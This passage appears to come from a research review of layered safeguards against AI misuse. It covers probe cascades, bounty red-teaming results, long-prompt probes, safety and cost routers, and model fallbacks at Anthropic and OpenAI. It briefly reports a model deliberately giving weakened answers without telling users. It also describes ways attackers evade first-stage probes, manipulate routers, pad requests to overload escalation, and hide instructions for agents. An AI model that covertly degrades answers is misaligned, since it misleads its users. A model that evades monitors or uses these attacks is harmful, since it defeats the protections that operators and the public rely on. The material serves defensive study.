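For example, suppose the system flags an exchange when the combined score $z$ is above 0, and the probe's score is 2. If the classifier's score is −2, $z$ is 0.2 and the system flags the exchange. The classifier's score outweighs the probe's only if it is further from 0, as with −4, which gives −0.7.

An attacker therefore has to evade only the probe if they can do so throughout the exchange, but once they trigger an escalation, they have to evade detection by the combined score.

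In December 2025, Anthropic ran the system on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic as a shadow deployment, which normally means recording the system's decisions without enforcing them. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the system flagged 0.05%, or about one in 110 of the escalated exchanges. Some of the flagged exchanges may have been harmful, so the false-alarm rate may be lower than 0.05%.

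### How much the red-teaming shows

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues invited outside red-teamers to attack each system, with bounties of up to $35,000. They counted a high-risk vulnerability whenever a single attack method got answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions, with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers. The table shows rough 95% intervals calculated from the counts.

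| System | Relative cost | High-risk vulnerabilities | Queries | Rate per million | Interval | Refusals in real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 10–32 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 8.8 | 1–32 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two language models | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 3–21 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 0.1–28 | 0.050% |

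The compute saving is well supported. On this scale, the Haiku 4.5 classifier would use about 50 units of compute if it read all traffic, so reading 5.5% of it should use about 2.8, close to the reported 3.5. If the older pair of classifiers still added 23.7% to the compute needed to run the main model, the new system would add less than 1%.

The improvement in safety is much less certain. The last system has the lowest vulnerability rate, but that rate is based on a single vulnerability, and a system no safer than the older pair would have about a 15% chance of doing this well. The evidence for exchange classification in general is stronger. The three systems that use it had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries combined, and if they were no safer than the older pair, they would have only about a 5% chance of doing this well.

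Cunningham, Wei and colleagues also changed the conditions for the last two systems by replacing four of the questions, raising the top reward and giving participants sample questions with the grading criteria. The systems protected different Claude models too, although earlier results suggested that the classifiers matter more than the model they protect.

Nobody found a method that got answers to all eight questions from the last system, after an estimated 1,736 hours of attempts. Participants in the bounty programme also found no such method against the cascade of two language models, but experts outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for it, with considerable effort and automated tools. Hours of human effort may also be a poor measure of resistance to automated attacks. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reported in October 2026 that the company had met its goal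 of building an automated method at least as good at finding jailbreaks as all its bounty participants combined, based on a comparison using its biological-weapons classifiers.

The refusal rates also need to be compared with care. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues compare the final system's 0.05% with the original paper's 0.38%, an apparent sevenfold improvement. But the 0.38% represents only about 19 of 5,000 conversations, and it came from classifiers with different training and thresholds. Their own version of the older design refused 0.073%. The final system refused slightly more than the two systems in between.

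Anthropic also reads activations to look for misbehaviour by the model itself. Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* in December 2026 that tools for translating a model's internal activity into text were becoming the basis of monitors the company runs in production. Lindsey's team did not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. It sees a growing need for them because newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, which leaves less for a text-based monitor to read. The cascades at Anthropic and Google are meant only to stop misuse by users. *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of January 2026* (2026) notes that neither project studied whether reinforcement learning could teach a model to evade its probes.

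### Google's probes for very long prompts

Kramár and colleagues trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, which can closely resemble ordinary security work. The probes read only the user's input, at one middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash. The main difficulty was that probes trained on short prompts failed on long ones, and Gemini accepts prompts of about a million tokens.

One common design, the attention probe, learns how much weight to give each token and takes a weighted average of the tokens' scores. If a prompt of 900,000 tokens contains 50 harmful ones, and each of those gets 150 times the weight of an ordinary token, together they still have less than 1% of the total weight, so the other tokens largely determine the average.

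MultiMax, the probe that served as the main comparison in *Speculative Probing*, avoids this by keeping only the highest scores. If $y_j$ is its small network's output for token $j$ and the $v_h$ are learned vectors, the probe's score is

$$s = \sum_{h=1}^{H} \max_j\; v_h^\top y_j.$$

A harmful passage now counts as much in a long prompt as in a short one, but a long prompt offers more chances for a false alarm. If each token had an independent one-in-a-million chance of a misleadingly high score, a 1,000-token prompt would trigger the probe 0.1% of the time and a 900,000-token prompt 59% of the time.

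Kramár and colleagues therefore chose a compromise that takes a weighted average within each ten-token window and keeps the highest average. Like the averaging in Anthropic's probe, this allows a short passage to trigger a flag but prevents a single token from doing so alone. The table gives error rates as percentages.

| Classifier | False alarms, long prompts | Missed attacks, long prompts | Missed attacks, known jailbreaks | Missed attacks, rewritten by a language model | Weighted error |
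|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, plain average | 0.5 | 99.1 | 70.5 | 47.6 | 6.18 |
| Attention probe | 0.0 | 87.9 | 2.4 | 43.4 | 3.53 |
| Attention probe, trained on long prompts | 1.2 | 1.3 | 3.3 | 35.5 | 2.38 |
| MultiMax | 7.8 | 0.4 | 5.2 | 44.8 | 5.35 |
| Ten-token windows | 1.2 | 3.0 | 2.4 | 42.5 | 2.64 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as classifier | 0.7 | 6.1 | 8.7 | 20.7 | 2.04 |

The window probe cut the share of attacks missed in long prompts from 87.9% to 3.0%, even though it was trained without any long prompts. Training the ordinary attention probe on long prompts worked slightly better but made training 22 times as expensive.

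The weighted error in the last column is much lower than most of the miss rates because it counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. The probe's weighted error is 2.64%, but it missed 42.5% of the attacks that another model had rewritten as part of a story, about twice as many as Gemini 2.5 Flash missed.

In Kramár and colleagues' results, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro have lower weighted errors than any of the probes, although they write that their best probe outperforms all the language models they tested. The uncertainty is wide enough that it is fairer to call the best probe and the language models comparable. The probe's clear advantage is that it cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as the language models.

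Their cascade uses two thresholds. It accepts a prompt if the probe's score is below the lower one, flags it if the score is above the upper one, and sends only the rest to a language model. The cascade therefore can't catch an attack that scores below the lower threshold. Sending 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error than using either the probe or Flash alone. The cascade could also beat Flash at about a fiftieth of its cost, which by the formula means sending it roughly 2% of prompts. The error bars for most of these settings overlap.

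Google has used these findings to deploy probes against cyberattack requests in Gemini products. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their methods do not significantly reduce the success of attacks adapted to the defence.

### Escalating by topic or by difficulty

A first stage can check a text's topic instead of estimating harm. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues describe OpenAI's two-tier monitor, citing the company's documentation for GPT-5. A fast classifier checks only whether the text concerns biology, and a second classifier that uses more compute examines the text that does. Topic is easier to recognise than intent, so the first stage should miss few plainly worded requests about biological weapons. However, it also escalates harmless text about biology, such as students' homework, and a request disguised as a different subject could still get past it.

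In *SafeRoute*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) instead send a larger guard model the examples that a small one is likely to get wrong. They ran Llama Guard 3 models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on labelled examples. They gave each example the routing label 1 if only the large guard was right, and 0 otherwise. They then trained a small network to predict this label from the small guard's last hidden state.

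Lee and colleagues scored the guards with F1, which combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of harmful examples caught. On one benchmark, the small guard got 0.67 and the large guard 0.71. A perfect router between them would have scored 0.81 while using the large guard's verdict for only 5.27% of examples.

The trained router fell well short of that. It sent 19.7% of examples to the large guard and reached an average F1 score of 0.755 over six benchmarks, versus 0.67 for the small guard and 0.75 for the large one. On one benchmark of real user prompts, it took 75 seconds, compared with 149 for the large guard and 33 for the small one. Escalating whenever the small guard was unsure worked less well, because one cannot tell from the small guard's uncertainty whether the large guard would do better.

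SafeRoute can escalate examples that the small guard rates as safe, so it can catch some of the harmful ones the small guard misses. But most of the gain came from fewer false alarms. The average share of harmful examples caught across the six benchmarks rose only from about 73% to 74%. On the benchmark with the 5.27% figure, that share fell from 66.3% to 64.5%, because the large guard caught fewer harmful answers than the small one. These results come from a corrected version of the paper. Lee and colleagues re-ran every experiment after a reader found an input-formatting error.

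### When the first stage meets an unfamiliar attack

In November 2026, Kisielewicz and colleagues published a direct test of how a cascade handles kinds of attack that its first stage was not trained on. The test used requests to websites rather than prompts to chatbots. They inserted known attacks into recorded browsing traffic and left one family of attacks at a time out of the first stage's training data. The second stage was Jev, a commercial model that takes a request and returns the probability that it is an attack.

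The first stage forwarded the 20% of traffic it ranked most suspicious, and the whole cascade could flag about 5% of harmless traffic. The table shows detection rates for path traversal attacks, which try to reach files outside a website's permitted folders, and for a separate set of 423 recent exploits.

| First stage | Path traversal, left out of training | Recent exploits |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier based on short character sequences | 19% | – |
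| ModernBERT, a small fine-tuned language model | 79% | – |
| Hand-written rules | 97% | 73% |
| None (Jev alone) | 99% | 98% |

The character-based classifier did little better than chance at ranking the unfamiliar attacks, with an AUROC of 0.553. Forwarding a random 20% of traffic would forward 20% of attacks, and the cascade caught 19%. The second stage was excellent, but the first stage forwarded too few of the attacks to it.

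Tests on familiar attacks would not have revealed the problem. Used alone, with the same 5% limit on false alarms, the character-based classifier caught 97.3% of path traversal attacks when it had been trained on that family and 2.1% when it had not. Across ten training runs, ModernBERT caught between 50% and 81% of the unfamiliar attacks, but at least 98.4% of the familiar ones in every run.

Escalating only the uncertain cases would not have been enough either. ModernBERT gave between 37% and 60% of the unfamiliar attacks a probability below 0.05 of being attacks. In a cascade like Google's, many such attacks would probably fall below the lower threshold and so not be escalated.

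The hand-written rules did not depend on training data and forwarded most attacks in every family, but they also had gaps. The recent exploits included 35 that bypass a website's login checks, often with requests that look like ordinary use. The rules gave 80% of these a score of zero, and the cascade flagged only 29%.

Probes on a large language model use much richer information than character sequences, so they may well generalise better. They can still fail in the same way, as the plain-average probe did when it missed 99.1% of attacks in long prompts. Anthropic and Google tested for part of this risk. Anthropic kept some red-teamers' attempts out of the training data, but those red-teamers may have used the same kinds of attack as the others. Google tested on long prompts and jailbreaks that were absent from training, which is closer to leaving out a whole family of attacks.

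An attacker can also drive up the computation needed by sending harmless requests that the first stage always escalates. If the escalation rate is 5.5% and the probe uses almost no computation, each such request takes about 18 times as much computation to check as the average one. Kisielewicz and colleagues found that long filler text made Cloudflare's Clef model escalate 97% of harmless requests. A second stage that can examine ten requests a second could normally keep up with about 200 ordinary requests a second, but about ten padded requests a second would fill it.

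## Sending requests to cheaper or safer models

Most model routers aim to save money, so they send easy-looking requests to a cheap model, which may refuse harmful requests less reliably than an expensive one. A service can also use a router for safety, by sending risky requests to a model that handles them more carefully or is less able to help with them. Anthropic did this with Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, and OpenAI began routing some sensitive conversations to reasoning models in 2025. However, choosing a model for each request may improve safety only slightly. In *False Floors*, Bhatti and Vaddina (2026) found that their router mostly gave every request to the same model when the requests came from unfamiliar categories of harm.

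### Why cost routers pick weaker refusals

*MultiTurnRoute* (2026) lists OpenAI's GPT-5 and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry among the commercial products that use model routers. A typical router estimates the probability that the expensive model would give the better answer, and uses that model only if the estimate reaches a threshold. If the threshold is 0.3, a hard maths problem that scores 0.7 goes to the expensive model. A plainly worded request for help breaking into a house might score 0.1 and go to the cheap model, even if only the expensive model would refuse it.

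*How Robust Are Router-LLMs?* (Kassem, Schölkopf and Jin, 2025) tested three open routers trained on 80,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers, and on 120,000 synthetic examples. It also tested two commercial routers on Amazon's Bedrock service. The table shows the percentage of requests that each router sent to the more capable of its two models.

| Router | Simple maths | Harmful requests |
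|---|---|---|
| Matrix factorisation (open) | 100 | 4 |
| BERT, a small language model (open) | 98 | 8 |
| Llama-3-8B (open) | 100 | 48 |
| Bedrock, Claude models | 64 | 10 |
| Bedrock, Llama models | 70 | 69.3 |

The open routers chose between GPT-4o and Mistral-7B. GPT-4o refused all 50 harmful requests when they were plainly worded, while Mistral answered all of them. The matrix-factorisation router sent 48 of the 50 to Mistral, so a service using it would have given harmful answers to requests that GPT-4o would have refused. The same router sent every simple sum to GPT-4o, although Mistral could have done them just as well.

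The preference votes are a likely cause. Kassem and colleagues found close matches in the router's training data for 45 of the 48 requests that went to Mistral. People who vote on harmful requests may prefer the model that complies, or see little difference between two refusals. Either would train the router to rate the expensive model no higher on such requests. The two Bedrock results are harder to interpret, because Kassem and colleagues do not report how often those Claude and Llama models refused.

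If a router sends a share $s$ of harmful requests to the strong model, the harmful-response rate of the whole system is

$$h = s\,h_{\text{strong}} + (1-s)\,h_{\text{weak}},$$

provided the router's choices are unrelated to which requests each model refuses. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *RerouteGuard*, measured these rates on 250 harmful prompts, most of them jailbreaks. GPT-4o gave harmful answers to 10.4% and Mixtral-8x7B to 76%. With half the prompts going to each model, the formula gives 43.2%. The four routers in the test scored between 40.4% and 45.2%, about what one would get by tossing a coin.

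Deployed routers could do worse than the tested ones. The researchers set each threshold so that exactly half of the harmful prompts went to GPT-4o, but a real service would set it using ordinary traffic. The matrix-factorisation router's median score was 0.103 on harmful prompts and between 0.160 and 0.262 on three sets of ordinary questions. A threshold that split the ordinary questions evenly would therefore send well over half of the harmful prompts to the weak model. If it sent 90% of them there, the harmful-response rate would be 69%.

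### RerouteGuard's detector

Crafted text added to a request can also influence which model a router chooses. Before a request reaches the router, RerouteGuard checks it for such text by comparing it with requests known to be normal.

An encoder turns each of two prompts into a vector. A small classifier then uses the vectors to judge whether the prompts are of the same kind, meaning both normal or both manipulated. Zhang and colleagues trained the two parts together with the loss

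$$L = 0.65\,L_{\text{pair}} + 0.35\,L_{\text{contrast}}.$$

The first term penalises wrong judgements about pairs. The second pulls the vectors of similar prompts together and pushes those of different kinds apart. About half of the mixed pairs combined a normal question with a manipulated copy of it. Both prompts in such a pair have the same topic, so the classifier has to rely on the added text to tell them apart.

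RerouteGuard compares each new prompt with four normal ones and blocks the new prompt if at least three comparisons suggest manipulation. The check takes 0.009 seconds, while the routers take 0.04 to 8 seconds.

The detector was 99% to 100% accurate on every combination of three manipulation methods and four sets of questions, with an average false-alarm rate below 2.5%. On simple questions, it cut the manipulation success rate from 86–100% to zero. A perplexity filter, which blocks unnatural text, missed manipulations written in fluent prose. Meta's Prompt Guard caught most manipulated prompts but also flagged nearly all normal ones.

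These results are for different examples of manipulation methods that also appeared in training. When attackers optimised against both the detector and the router, the strongest version of the attack succeeded 26% to 32% of the time. RerouteGuard also flagged about 4% of complex but ordinary questions, which is a high rate if flagged prompts are blocked. A service could send flagged prompts to the strong model instead, but that would let attackers run up its costs.

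RerouteGuard's main detection tests used ordinary questions, so they measure protection against wasted money and poor answers better than protection against harmful answers. It also can't protect against harmful requests that nobody has manipulated. The routers in this study gave harmful answers to more than 40% of prompts without any manipulation, and the detector would leave that rate roughly unchanged.

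### Claude Fable 5's fallback to a weaker model

Claude Fable 5 was Anthropic's most capable generally available model at launch. Classifiers check every request to it. If they detect one about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an attempt at distillation (using a model's outputs to train a competitor), a less capable model, initially Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. The user sees a notice and still gets an answer, which Anthropic considers a far better experience than a refusal.

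Here the weaker model is the safer choice because the danger comes from Fable's abilities. Opus 4.8 can be safer without refusing more often than Fable, as long as its answers would help an attacker much less. A cost router that sends a harmful request to a weak model unintentionally provides some of the same protection, but many harmful requests, such as those for hate speech, take little ability to fulfil.

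Anthropic reported that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions and that it had deliberately made them too cautious. The 5% figure includes both correct triggers and false alarms, and because malicious users are rare, most fallbacks probably affected legitimate users. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* describes a false alarm in which the question "What is protein?" triggered a fallback, though the same question later got a normal answer.

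Evidence about missed attacks is more limited. Testers in an external bug bounty found no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours, although the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief initial test. Fable also made no progress on a set of offensive cybersecurity tasks when the classifiers were on. However, in that evaluation Anthropic gave blocked requests no answer, so the result does not show how much an attacker could learn from Opus 4.8's replacement answers. The evaluation also did not include attempts to evade the safeguards.

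The strongest complaints concerned a different safeguard, which did not switch models. For some requests about AI research, Fable gave deliberately weakened answers without telling the user. Fortune (2026) reported Anthropic's estimate that this affected about 0.03% of traffic. Critics objected that users could not tell which answers had been weakened. Anthropic then made the safeguard visible. In *Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash*, Anthropic's developer account, ClaudeDevs, apologised and warned that visible safeguards are easier to work around. Keeping them robust would therefore mean more false alarms until the classifiers improved. A notice after each failed attempt helps an attacker, who can keep changing the request until no notice appears.

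In August, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced a new classifier that reduced biology fallbacks by about 85% in the company's tests. The classifier used at launch had blocked almost all biology questions so that users in other fields could get the model sooner. The new classifier lets through everyday questions about health and education but still redirects professional work in areas such as virology and toxicology. The company checked that it still generally triggered on harmful requests but did not publish the share it misses.

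According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, biology requests currently go to Opus 5 and offensive cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8. A narrow set of requests about developing advanced language models can also cause a switch. The classifiers read files, search results and stored memories as well as the user's message, so a web page can cause a switch even when the user's message would not. The conversation then stays on the weaker model until the user switches back. If the user has turned off automatic switching, a flagged request pauses the conversation instead.

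Anthropic charges for some requests that it blocks before the model produces any output, to disrupt coordinated attacks on the safeguards. It charges only for blocks by the classifiers with the lowest false-alarm rates, which as of September 2026 were those for biology, distillation and language-model development.

Anthropic has extended the approach to newer models. *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* describes fallbacks from Opus 5 to Opus 4.8 for some cybersecurity requests, and from Opus 5.5 to Opus 5 for risky biology requests. According to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, Opus 5's cybersecurity check uses the same kind of cascade that Anthropic had tested on Sonnet 4.5. It starts with a probe, but ends in a switch of models instead of a refusal.

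### OpenAI's routing of sensitive conversations

OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025 with a router that chose between a fast chat model and slower reasoning models. Fortune (2025) reported a backlash over inconsistent routing, and OpenAI said it had fixed faults in the system. In September, OpenAI announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) that the router would send conversations to a reasoning model if the system detected signs of acute distress, whichever model the user had chosen. In OpenAI's tests, reasoning models had followed safety guidelines more consistently and resisted adversarial prompts better.

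This sends the user to a model that does more computation, unlike Fable's fallback. The main risk in such a conversation is a careless or encouraging reply, which a more capable model should be better at avoiding.

Many users objected. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025) that the system switched models for individual messages and then switched back, and that ChatGPT would name the active model if asked. Users got no other notice, The Decoder reported, and the trigger covered emotional topics beyond acute distress. Some users found that their messages had gone to a variant called "gpt-5-chat-safety".

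OpenAI has not given an error rate for the router in its main posts about it, but false alarms are hard to avoid because these conversations are rare. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. If a detector caught 90% of those messages and wrongly flagged 1% of all others, only about one flagged message in 23 would be a true case. OpenAI acknowledges this trade-off and accepts some false alarms in order to catch more real cases. A false alarm gives the user a slower or more guarded answer, which is less harmful than a missed crisis but can still annoy many people.

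Checking each message on its own can also miss a danger that is clear only from earlier messages. OpenAI later introduced safety summaries, short notes about earlier warning signs that ChatGPT can use in rare, high-risk situations.

The same October post reports 65% to 80% fewer undesirable responses in several areas of mental health, but attributes this mainly to an update of the default model. On a set of difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, the updated GPT-5 met OpenAI's standards 91% of the time, up from 77% for the previous version. Switching away from the default model helps less as that model improves.

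A safeguard can be lost when a company removes a costly or unpopular feature that uses the same router. In December 2025, OpenAI stopped automatically switching free users and subscribers to its cheapest plan to reasoning models, according to a release note quoted in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs*. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* reports that this also ended the routing of distressed users on those plans. OpenAI justified this by saying that the new default, GPT-5.2 Instant, scored better on safety benchmarks. There were also commercial reasons. The router had raised the share of free users who used reasoning models from under 1% to 7%, which was expensive, and a source told WIRED that slow answers had reduced daily use.

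OpenAI also uses Fable-style fallbacks. According to ThreatCluster's *Launch of Cyber Safety Measures for GPT-5.3-Codex Model*, the company reroutes high-risk cybersecurity requests from its coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, to the less capable GPT-5.2. Developers can regain access by verifying their identity. After complaints similar to those about ChatGPT, a post quoted in the forum thread *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex* promised to notify users when their requests were being rerouted.

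### Predicting which model is safer

Anthropic and OpenAI decide in advance where each kind of risky request should go. A router could instead learn from data which model is safest for each request. *RADE* (2026) argues that routers should consider how severe a failure would be, as well as how good the answer is likely to be. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Quality in Large Language Model Routing*, built a router called SCRouter that scores safety separately. It picks the option with the highest value of

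$$(1-\mu)\big[(1-w)\,U + w\,S\big] - \mu C,$$

where $U$ is the predicted usefulness of the answer, $S$ its predicted safety, $C$ its cost and $\mu$ the weight on saving money. A small classifier sets $w$, the probability that the request is security-sensitive.

For example, leaving cost aside, suppose model A scores 0.9 for usefulness and 0.5 for safety, while model B scores 0.7 and 0.95. For an ordinary question with $w = 0.02$, A has the higher combined score, 0.89 to 0.71. For a suspicious one with $w = 0.95$, B's is higher, 0.94 to 0.52.

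A model's safety and usefulness scores can differ a lot. Among 12 models, Foundation-Sec-8B ranked first for safety and ninth for usefulness, while the larger Qwen3.5-27B ranked ninth for safety and fourth for usefulness. On safety questions from unfamiliar sources, SCRouter closed 46% to 50% of the gap between choosing at random and always choosing the best option, depending on its text encoder. The best earlier router closed 20%. But random choice is an easy standard to beat, and a developer who used the safest model for everything would also beat it.

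Bhatti and Vaddina made that comparison, mainly using data from HELM Safety, which records the answers of 44 models to 393 harmful requests in seven categories. They counted an answer as harmful if either of two automatic judges did. Their router predicted from the text of a request how likely each model was to answer harmfully and chose the model with the lowest predicted risk. To imitate new kinds of misuse, they held out whole categories when training it.

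They then compared the router with the best single model, which they chose in two ways. A developer can only choose the model that did best on the training categories. Researchers can also choose the one that did best on the test results. The table shows harm rates averaged over many groups of models. A rate of 0.223 means that 22.3% of requests got a harmful answer.

| Models available | Best model on test data | Best model on training data | Router |
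|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.187 | 0.230 | 0.223 |
| 3 | 0.128 | 0.195 | 0.181 |
| 5 | 0.065 | 0.162 | 0.139 |
| 44 | 0.000 | 0.113 | 0.082 |

With two models, the router looks clearly worse than the first comparison model and slightly better than the second. The first comparison is unfair because it relies on results from the new category, which nobody has when choosing a model. For example, suppose model A gives harmful answers to 10% of the training requests and model B to 12%, but on a new category the rates are 30% and 15%. A developer would have chosen A, so a router that gives harmful answers to 28% of the new requests is an improvement, even though it looks much worse than B.

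Bhatti and Vaddina chose a model on the test data separately for each held-out part, which made this comparison especially generous. The choice could therefore reach zero with 44 models, even though no single model was harmless on every part. When they had to choose one model for all the test data, its advantage over the model chosen on training data fell from 0.045–0.113 to 0.022–0.084. With two models, this advantage is still larger than the router's gain of 0.007.

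That gain is small in any case, equal to about three of the 393 requests. The median difference between the router and the model chosen using the training data was zero, because the router sent every request to that same model in 82% to 91% of pool cells (each cell is one group of models tested on one held-out part of the data). The comparison was mostly between two ways of choosing a single model, so it provides little support for choosing a model for each request.

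The way they tuned the router explains this. For each model $i$, it blends the predicted risk for the request, $p_i(x)$, with that model's average predicted risk, $\bar p_i$:

$$s_i(x) = \lambda\,p_i(x) + (1-\lambda)\,\bar p_i.$$

Suppose model A has an average risk of 0.20 and model B has 0.25, but for one request their predicted risks are 0.30 and 0.10. With $\lambda = 1$, the router uses only the predictions for that request and picks B. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the scores are 0.21 for A and 0.235 for B, so it picks A. With $\lambda = 0$, it uses only the averages and picks A for every request. Tuning on the training data almost always set $\lambda$ to zero, because the predictions for individual requests were too unreliable on unfamiliar categories. Their AUROC was 0.651. With two models, a router using only these predictions would have needed an AUROC of about 0.786 to match the model chosen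 on the training data.

Even when the router didn't use the model chosen on the training data, it usually sent every request to one other model. In a follow-up analysis with two models, choosing a fixed model by its average predicted risk accounted for 98.2% of the gain. A perfect router would have reduced the harm rate by about 0.08, so better predictions could still make routing worthwhile.

Routing worked well when the test requests came from familiar categories. The AUROC rose to 0.856, and the router beat even the best model on test data, by 0.024 with two models. Routing could therefore help a service whose harmful requests change little, but attackers have a reason to try new kinds of requests.

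The size of the effect depends heavily on the dataset. Of seven safety-test datasets, only this one showed a large gap between the two ways of choosing a model. About a quarter of its requests concern copyright, and without them the extra gap caused by unfamiliar categories fell from 0.041 to 0.011. Using a single safe model also has a drawback, because the least harmful model refused harmless requests 1.62 times as often as the median model.

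These results do not directly apply to Fable's fallback, which exists to preserve usefulness. Giving everyone Opus 4.8 would probably have been at least as safe, but users would have lost Fable's abilities in the more than 95% of sessions that never triggered a switch. Comparing only harm rates leaves out that benefit.

A router that chooses a model only once, before work starts, can also do little about attacks that arrive later. Bhatti and Vaddina calculate that even a perfect router of this kind would reduce harm by at most two percentage points in AgentDojo, a test that hides malicious instructions in the data agents read. Anthropic's classifiers also check the files and search results a model reads as it works, so they can switch models after the work has begun.
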